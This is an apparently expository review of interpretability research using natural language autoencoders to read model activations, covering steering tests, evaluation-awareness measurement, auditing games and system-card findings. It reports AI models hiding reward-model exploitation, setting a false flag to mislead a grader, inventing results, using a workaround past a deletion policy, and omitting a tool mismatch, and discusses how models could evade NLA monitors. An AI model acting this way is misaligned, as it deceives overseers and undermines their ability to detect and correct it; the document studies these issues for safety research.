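Because the test subtracts one reconstruction from the other, it can examine a single claim even when most of the description is wrong. If the verbalizer invented a quotation and the edit leaves it in place, the quotation affects both reconstructions and its influence largely cancels. A success therefore supports only the words that changed. The rescaling also hides the size of Δ, because it stretches a tiny Δ to the same length as a large one. The claim-by-claim tests showed that many claims barely move the reconstruction, so a researcher should check the original size of Δ before drawing conclusions from its effect on the model.

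### From rabbit to mouse

The first experiment uses the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 follows with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that an earlier model, Claude Haiku 3.5, represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations at the line break was consistent with this finding. It repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but also details that were not in the prompt, such as a request for help with a poem.

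Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they added the resulting vector at the line break with α at 0.5 or above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

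Adding the vector at the line break changed a word several tokens later, as one would expect if Claude had planned the rhyme at that point. But the edited description mentioned mice repeatedly, so a vector built from it might make "mouse" more likely in any text, whether or not Claude had been planning to write "rabbit".

In a stricter version of the test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, scaled to the same length, instead of adding a difference. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. For Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, and the model consistently wrote "mouse".

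Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be reconstructed well enough. The result on Haiku makes the first explanation plausible. Claude could also have arrived at "rabbit" near the end of the line without using the earlier plan, since the prompt still mentioned a carrot. In any of these cases, the description could be right about what the activation contained even though the couplet did not depend on that activation alone.

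### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

The second experiment avoids the problem with the mice. A system prompt contained a one-line formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

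The NLA described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward, suspecting a test, and still weighing both kinds of answer. The researchers changed statements such as "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized" in the description of the last character of the formula's tag, where the reward seemed to be most strongly represented. Because the verbalizer writes a different description each time, they averaged the vectors from five descriptions, and repeated the procedure ten times with new ones. Adding the averaged vector at that character made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and all its answers were still numbers.

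This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not supply the answer. It replaced "reward" with "penalty", neither of which is a number. To produce an odd number, the model had to use the information about the reward when choosing what to write. The comparison with a random vector also matters, because almost any disturbance might change a finely balanced choice.

Claude also gave odd numbers when there was no formula. A vector that only erased the information about the reward would therefore produce the same result as one that turned the reward into a penalty. Asking for any number, odd or even, would help to distinguish the two, because a model that had only lost the information would have no reason to avoid even numbers.

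The experimental setup is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward, small details of the prompt, or small details of the numerical calculation greatly altered how often Claude gave even numbers. The researchers say the experiment appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld give a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the edited wording into the model, so it may work like an extra line in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. On this reading, the experiment shows that some state is causally connected to the choice. That state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, since steering would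 move any of them in the same direction.

### Adding and removing doubt

An edit test uses the reconstructor to change the model's activations, which may work well even if the verbalizer describes activations badly. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is the largest independent test of such edits. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers and often interrupts its reasoning with remarks like "Wait". The NLA's descriptions end with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two fixed texts: "Wait, let me double-check that" (the doubt edit) or a sentence that continued the calculation (the continue edit).

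The test used two paragraph breaks from each of 200 correct solutions, one where the model had continued normally and one just before it wrote "Wait". The table shows how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt after a single, fairly weak intervention.

| Position of the break | No vector | Random vector of the same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
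| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |

Each edit shifted the model's behavior the way its text described, and by much more than a random vector did. As with the mice, though, the text of the doubt edit contained the word "Wait", and Vitenko measured doubt by looking for words like that.

Averaging many edits gave less consistent results. Vitenko averaged the vectors from the continue edit at 35 places in one solution where the model was about to express doubt. Adding this average at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. Judging by the text of the doubt edit, its average over the same 35 places should have had the opposite effect, but it did not measurably increase doubt at any of three strengths. Subtracting the averaged continue vector did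 increase doubt, nearly doubling the number of doubting paragraphs even at the lowest strength.

The two edits have opposite meanings, but their averaged vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022. Vitenko suggests that the doubt edit added little because the model was already about to doubt at all 35 places. That may well be true, but nobody could have predicted it by reading the edits.

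The edits also worked although the NLA described the model's reasoning poorly. Its FVE was 0.63 on web pages and chats but 0.30 on reasoning, and one published description quotes a sentence that is not in the solution. Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer was needed. Someone could test this by writing two short texts by hand, one about checking and one about continuing, and giving them directly to the reconstructor. If the resulting vector steered the model just as well, the edits' success would be evidence about the reconstructor but little evidence about the accuracy of the descriptions.

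Another useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false. In the rhyme experiment, for example, researchers could change the invented request for help with a poem into a request for help with a letter. If that edit changed the model's behaviour as much as editing a true claim does, the test would not distinguish true claims from false ones.

Šekrst and Geld still recommend edits of this kind as a low-effort check on claims about what a state does. If rewriting such a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and auditors should mark the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

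### A rigged calculator

Researchers can check a translation with other tools that don't use the reconstructor. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

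The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

They compared this account with an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that Lindsey and colleagues used in the Dallas experiment. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the features for 91 influenced it more.

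The graph, which was made without using the descriptions, supports the most important part of the account, that 491 came from Claude's own calculation. It does not establish what the references to deception meant. A graph only estimates influence, and in the Dallas experiment researchers had to make a swap to confirm the estimate.

In a broader comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check whether the features active in an activation supported the claims in its description, and found generally strong agreement. They add that agreement is hard to measure because the claims are often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history, for example, would support a claim that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, but it couldn't show whether the text named a particular king. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the translations' themes, which were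 already their most reliable part.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what will happen when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by editing prompts instead of activations. They collected examples of odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and had an AI investigator try changes to the prompt, with 30 responses for each version.

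In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when the inputs are 10 and 2. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

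The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This was true for both target models, and also when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Having another model tune each tool's prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

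The tools did affect the predictions, sometimes by revealing a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised. But they misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel the gains. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. For changes that altered behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

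A capable model that reads the whole conversation is a hard baseline to beat, and a careful reader may be able to guess the causes of many of these behaviours. Even so, the result is consistent with the idea that identifying a state is different from explaining it.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither longer training nor a better NLA raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

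### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can observe

The most important use of these methods so far is measuring evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. Developers usually look for this suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but a model could have it without writing it down. Researchers have no known correct answers to compare the NLA's measurements against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether its measurements of Opus 4.6 rose and fell when they should.

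The researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The main difficulty was distinguishing references to a test from remarks about the format of the task.

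Requiring only one description out of 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If each description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test for no good reason, independently of the others, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The researchers therefore needed a comparison with transcripts where suspicion was unlikely, which was the first of three manipulations.

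The researchers compared sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use. The measure counted two of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as aware, or 4%. It counted more than 5% as aware on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The 4% is a rough baseline. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% might not differ from ordinary use. But transcripts from other users also scored low, so a very high baseline is unlikely.

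To steer the model, the researchers used a vector, the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, only one of which announced a test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This happened even on question sets where the model never mentioned being tested.

Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

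The staged blackmail test, in which Claude learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, gave the opposite result. The NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it openly. Sampling partly explains this, because 50 tokens are a small part of a response that runs to thousands, and the model may state its suspicion in only one or two sentences. But sampling can't explain why the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test.

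Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

### Suspecting a test or recognising an exam question

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model distinguishes evaluations from real use, but they object to calling it a belief about being tested. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would also be stronger in evaluations than in real use, and weaker after a realistic rewrite. It could respond to steering in the same way.

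Some of the published examples strengthen this objection. One description that the grader counted as showing awareness mentions "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions). A tutor who sets such questions would recognise them at once without suspecting that anyone was testing the tutor. Both of the Claude Code sessions that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure was apparently responding to the topic. The realistic version of the chemistry question removed both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test.

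Format explains the steering result less easily, because the vector came from an announcement about testing, not from an exam-like layout. But if the vector was still present in the activations given to the NLA, the descriptions may only have named what the researchers had added. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to unrelated texts and found that NLAs can name concepts added this way. Such a test shows that the NLA can detect a concept when it is present, but not what the activation contained before steering.

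Separating the two readings would take prompts in which the look of a test and the evidence for a test point in opposite directions:

| Prompt | Measured awareness if the NLA tracks a suspicion of being tested | Measured awareness if it tracks a test-like format |
|---|---|---|
| An exam question that the model has good reason to think a real student needs answered | Low | High |
| An ordinary-looking request that the model has good reason to think is staged | High | Low |

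The evidence in the second row should not include the word "test", because the verbalizer could then get that word from the prompt. The evidence could instead be a detail that reveals the set-up only to a reader who thinks about it, such as a customer's account number that matches the one in a published evaluation.

Researchers could then test two edits to the description in the blackmail scenario. One would change "constructed scenario" to "real company" and leave every remark about format alone, and the other would change the remarks about format and leave "constructed scenario" alone. If only the first edit made the model act as it does with real users, and did so across quite different tasks, the state would function in most of the ways people expect a belief to, and an auditor would have little reason to ask for more evidence.

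### A model that marks its suspicions

To test a detector properly, researchers need a model whose suspicions they can check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) describes one. The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on examples of its own reasoning, edited to remove all discussion of tests and of the sign. The finished model mostly stopped writing about tests in its reasoning but still put § in its answers, so researchers can use the sign to tell whether the model treated a given prompt as an evaluation.

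In an experiment similar to the one in the table above, the researchers also varied what they told the model about its situation. The next table gives the share of answers with the sign for three kinds of prompt: exam questions from MMLU, harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, and real conversations from the WildChat collection.

| What the system prompt stated | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
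|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the model is an X100 | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Also that this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Also that this is a deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Also that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

One added sentence took the sign from nearly all exam questions to almost none, so the sign did not track format alone. The model was combining the look of the prompt with what it had been told. It may have done so in a shallow way, because "not an evaluation" directly contradicts the condition in the rule it had learned. Without such a statement, the model relied on how the prompt looked. The sign was associated with prompts that the original Qwen model had recognised as test questions, but not with those where Qwen had suspected the user of testing it.

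Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. Their activation oracle was trained on the original Qwen and had no information about the sign's new meaning. They asked it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) at the best position they found, which was just before the model starts to reason. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain harmful requests with hints that they might be tests.

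| Source of prompts | Activation oracle | Same model without oracle training |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 |

These results are weak for a detector, and they still overstate how well the oracle does. The researchers tried 18 ways of questioning the oracle and chose the one that scored best on these same prompts. When they also chose the best way for the untrained model, its median rose to 0.580. The untrained model's score of 0.196 on BBH is also far from chance, since reversing its answers would give 0.804, which is higher than the oracle's score. On BBH, whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, without any use of activations.

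The other methods did not do much better. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian lens reached 0.717.

The oracle's question may partly explain the failure. It presented evaluation and deployment as opposites, but this model still marked 98.3% of the exam questions when told that it was deployed. The model may also not have reached a decision by the point where the researchers read its activations, although reading them later, during its reasoning, did not improve the results. The study covers one model with one training recipe, and the sign is only a proxy for awareness. In other respects, the task should have been easier than detecting a real model's hidden suspicions, because this model relied on conspicuous cues.

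A vector that reliably changes what a model does may still be useless for telling what state the model was in beforehand. Of the directions the researchers tried, one probe's direction was the best at changing the model's behaviour. Pushing the activations along it raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. But when the researchers used the same direction to predict the sign in the unsteered model, its median AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. The edit tests on NLAs also work by adding vectors, so the same caution applies to them. Donnelly and colleagues did not include NLAs in their comparison, but researchers could use the sign to score an NLA's descriptions in the same way.

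## Does reading translations help auditors find what is wrong with a model?

A tool that often makes false statements can still help auditors make true discoveries, as long as they can check what it suggests. Its usefulness therefore has to be tested separately from its accuracy, by counting the discoveries auditors make with it. The best way to do this is on a model organism, where researchers already know what an auditor should find.

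### The chocolate recipes

During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's responses. Reward models have flaws that a language model can learn to exploit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to do this. Those researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could cause harm, such as a dislike of responses that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

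The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know the published paper about this model. It could talk to the target and, in some conditions, search the training data or read activations with an SAE or an NLA. It had to list as many odd behaviours as possible and identify the single cause behind them. An audit counted as a win if the report established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it only noted the chocolate.

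Auditors won an earlier version of this game using an SAE, but only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. Such an SAE may mainly be a way to search for incriminating data, which helps little if the data are rare or the flaw has no single source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their SAE and their NLA on generic text.

Anthropic reports that auditors that could not search the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The table also shows results for auditors that could search either the pretraining data (the text from the first stage of training) or all the training data.

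| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an SAE | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Win rate rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All training data | No reliable gain | Win rate rose |

The invented documents were in the pretraining data. Auditors that could search only that data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA was nearly a distraction. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in later training stages and mostly searched there.

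In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions of it as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases in general. The NLA helped auditors connect a behaviour to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

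That is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that descriptions almost never connected a behaviour to the feature of the prompt that caused it. In the auditing game, the target had learned the connection itself from documents that discussed it by name, so a verbalizer only had to name a familiar idea, without working out what would have happened with a different prompt.

### What a win is worth

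Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The rubric from the earlier study gave auditors too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and kept it fixed for all the runs.

Some change of this kind was reasonable, since an auditor with no training data has little else to cite. But it also lets an auditor win by quoting a description, and descriptions are often false. The quoted claim was true in this game because researchers had made it true. The win rates don't measure how often an auditor with an NLA would make the same claim about a model for which it is false. Researchers could measure this by running the same auditor on an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5.

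The verbalizer also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its own parameters held some knowledge of the Oxford study. This hardly matters for the game, which tested whether the target had learned about the biases. If a copy of the target mentions the study, the target has probably learned about it too. Developers auditing their own models can also make such copies. But the mention is weaker evidence that the target's activations represented the study while it was writing the recipe.

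A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for one audit, but audits by AI agents are cheap to repeat. If each had a 13% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one win in ten would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

compared with about 0.26 if each had a 3% chance. Repeated audits of one model will not be fully independent, because they use the same tools and the same auditor. Someone must also recognise the correct report among the ten, which takes evidence from outside the NLA.

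### Faulty data and a false flag

Anthropic has also used NLAs on models whose flaws nobody planted. The best-supported discovery is about the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language the model was going to use, long before the switch, and almost never named other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning languages at random.

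The mention of vodka in the Russian transcript might have explained the switch, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model's fixation on Russian seemed out of proportion to anything in the prompts, so they suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses, and they later found those examples.

Anyone with access to the training data can check this discovery by reading the examples, without trusting the NLA. However, the researchers do not report retraining the model without the faulty data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

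In another case, the researchers used an NLA to test a hypothesis they already had, unlike in the language case, where the hypothesis had come from the NLA's descriptions. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a maths problem, such as 24, and then repeatedly wrote a wrong one, such as 48, with growing signs of frustration. The researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers. They report that the NLA's descriptions helped them trace this behaviour to the training data as well.

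The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is weaker. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway, and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about one.

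Anyone who reads the script can see that the model broke the rule and that the flag is false. Only the motive comes from the NLA, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no independent check of it. Their later experiment with odd and even numbers studies awareness of grading, but in a different model and for a different behaviour. A model might also write such a flag out of habit, copying the form of the instruction without planning to deceive. Researchers could test the motive by telling the model that nobody will grade the script, or by editing the grader out of the description and steering with the difference. If the flag then disappeared, the NLA's account would be much more credible.

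### Ordinary mistakes

Auditors may also want to know why a model gets something wrong when it has no hidden motive. In one test, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B about 900 competition maths problems and made it answer without writing any working. They read the released NLA's description of the last activation before each answer. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and the description pointed fairly clearly to the mistake in only two of those cases.

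One of the two problems asked for the smallest whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ − 1 nor 2ⁿ + 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are rare non-primes that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest is 561. When the researchers removed the Carmichael numbers from the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the right answer.

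The description seems to have identified the mistake, and the edit seems to have fixed it, but two controls weakened that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 could easily guess the mistake without the description. And on 65 problems that seemed suitable for the same method, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, while steering with an edit from another problem corrected 10, so almost any edit was about as likely to help. These NLAs are weaker than the ones Anthropic uses internally, and Gemma may have guessed many of its answers, in which case there was no reasoning to find.

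### Translations in system cards

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each major model. By mid-2026 these reports included a regular search with NLAs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the procedure:

1. Automated monitors flag transcripts in which the model's behaviour looks concerning.
2. A Claude-based investigator reads each transcript with an NLA. It looks for places where the model's internal state seems to contradict its written reasoning or to contain more than the model expressed.
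3. Claude groups the findings into recurring themes.
4. People review the result.

For Opus 5, this produced six themes, including treating a task as if someone were grading it and making up facts while internally representing them as made up. In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions contained phrases like "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the doubled total without a note.

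In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the task back to the user but used a workaround instead, and the descriptions just before that step suggested that it wrongly believed the user had approved. If the descriptions are right, the fault was a false belief about permission rather than a willingness to break rules. These faults call for different remedies, and an auditor could not tell them apart from the transcript alone.

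Anthropic also interprets some descriptions in the card cautiously. When the model wrote notes for its own future sessions, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly included "self-preservation". Anthropic points out that these phrases described the notes from the outside and did not express a wish to survive. It does not consider the behaviour concerning in itself, but plans to keep watching for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists ten patterns from a similar search. In one example, from a coding session where the model had no way to run code, it wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively". In the descriptions at those tokens, the model had never run the simulation and was inventing the result. The transcript already proves the invention, so the NLA adds only the claim that the model registered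 it. The verbalizer might also have inferred on its own that such a sentence was probably made up. Researchers could test this by giving the model a session in which it had run the simulation and checking whether the same sentence was still described as a fabrication.

Anthropic gives these findings little weight in its overall judgement. It concluded that the ten patterns resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The rest of the alignment assessment relies mainly on behaviour, including about 4,100 automated investigations of the model in simulated situations. To check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had another model look through 800 transcripts without an NLA. In the September card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", but attributes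 the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The evidence supports only that modest role. The cards present selected examples and do not report what share of findings other methods confirmed. The investigator had instructions to look for discrepancies, so it would probably report some from any large set of noisy descriptions. The activations also came mostly or entirely from early snapshots of the models, not the versions Anthropic released.

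Claude is also involved at nearly every step. The verbalizer is a Claude model that describes another Claude model, and other copies of Claude investigate and sort the descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier card for the same reason, arguing that evaluators drawn largely from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions. Human review of the themes helps, but reviewers who see a group of similar findings cannot easily tell whether the similarity comes from the target or the investigators.

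### When an audit finds nothing

In the auditing game, the target had a hidden motivation every time, and auditors with an NLA but no training data still missed it in at least 85% of runs. A failed audit should therefore change an auditor's mind very little. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a motivation of this kind. If an audit finds it 15% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

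(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The suspicion has fallen from 10% to 8.6%.

Even that win rate depended on reading the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through often named individual biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers used that depth for their main evaluations of NLAs, so auditors with no prior knowledge could easily have chosen it and missed the cause. An NLA that reads many layers at once, like the one Bazzani and Mossing built, might reduce this risk.

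How long the NLA is trained also matters. Mentions of reward models generally became more common as training went on, but they also jumped about halfway through and then fell back, and the researchers do not know why. An auditor who stopped training at the wrong point could miss a concept that would have appeared in a slightly different NLA's translations.

Auditors can also read only a small part of what a model computes. At about 500 tokens per activation, a description of one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would run to about five million tokens. Suppose a model represents a hidden plan at 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response. The chance that a random sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them is about

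1 − (1 − 20/5,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

The sample would miss the plan entirely more than four times out of five. In the auditing game, reward models came up most often at a single token, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Earlier work on the same model had suggested looking there. Auditors searching for an unfamiliar flaw wouldn't know which token to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rule out using NLAs on every token while a model is in training, though tools that need less compute, such as probes, might be practical for this.

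Some content, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, may never appear in any description, because a verbalizer copied from the target may be unable to put into words what the target cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say that it does not seem to have obstructed their audits so far. But auditors would not notice if it had. They can catch a false description when it contradicts the transcript, but an omission gives them nothing to check. The best way to test for this problem is to plant backdoors that other tools can detect, then count how many the NLA describes.

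The system-card searches are also limited because they start with transcripts that monitors have already flagged. The monitors might not flag a model that behaves well for bad reasons, so auditors might never use the NLA on the transcripts where it would be most useful.

### Training a model to look harmless

Developers who find worrying descriptions might try to train them away, for example by lowering the model's reward whenever the NLA mentions deception. This might make the model less deceptive, but it would reward any change that keeps deception out of the descriptions. The model could come to represent the same information at a layer the NLA does not read, or in a form that the verbalizer describes as something innocent. The descriptions would then look better without any change in the model's behaviour.

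This could happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it. A company could create a milder form of the same pressure by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the least worrying descriptions, or by adjusting its training data until the warnings stopped. Both practices favour models whose descriptions from this particular NLA look harmless, and some of those models may not be harmless.

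Training a new NLA on the finished model would partly help, because the training would again reward including whatever information helps rebuild the activations. But if the finished model has learned to avoid certain ideas, a verbalizer copied from it may avoid them too. A verbalizer copied from an earlier snapshot would not have learned to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs seem to work well on differently trained versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. Heavy training against the NLA could prevent this transfer.

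Translations are most reliable as evidence if developers use them only for audits, not for training. Developers who do train on them need at least one other method that played no part in the training, such as a probe or a set of behavioural tests, to check whether the model itself changed or only the translations did.

### How Anthropic describes the results

In its public announcement, Anthropic repeats the developers' advice to read for themes and confirm findings by other means. It also calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously. But the announcement is titled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some of its wording is stronger than the technical paper's.

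In the false flag case, the announcement says that NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection, whereas the paper says that the descriptions "suggest" it. The announcement also says that NLAs helped researchers discover the training data that "caused" the language switching, whereas the paper says that the data "corroborated" a hypothesis. The announcement reports that, according to the NLA, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but it omits the paper's warning that such percentages are not calibrated.

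In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach notes that a video released with the research presented it as "mind reading" for AI. He accepts that the method works but complains that the press release omits three structural problems. Anthropic's announcement discusses two serious limitations, false statements and high cost, but omits the method's dependence on the layer it reads, the possibility that some information cannot be put into words, and the fact that auditors with an NLA did not find significantly more odd behaviours.

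The system cards use both ways of writing. In the September card, Anthropic defines one pattern as "The model makes something up and internally knows it was fabricated". In its worked example a few pages later, Anthropic writes only that the NLA's explanations "indicated" this.
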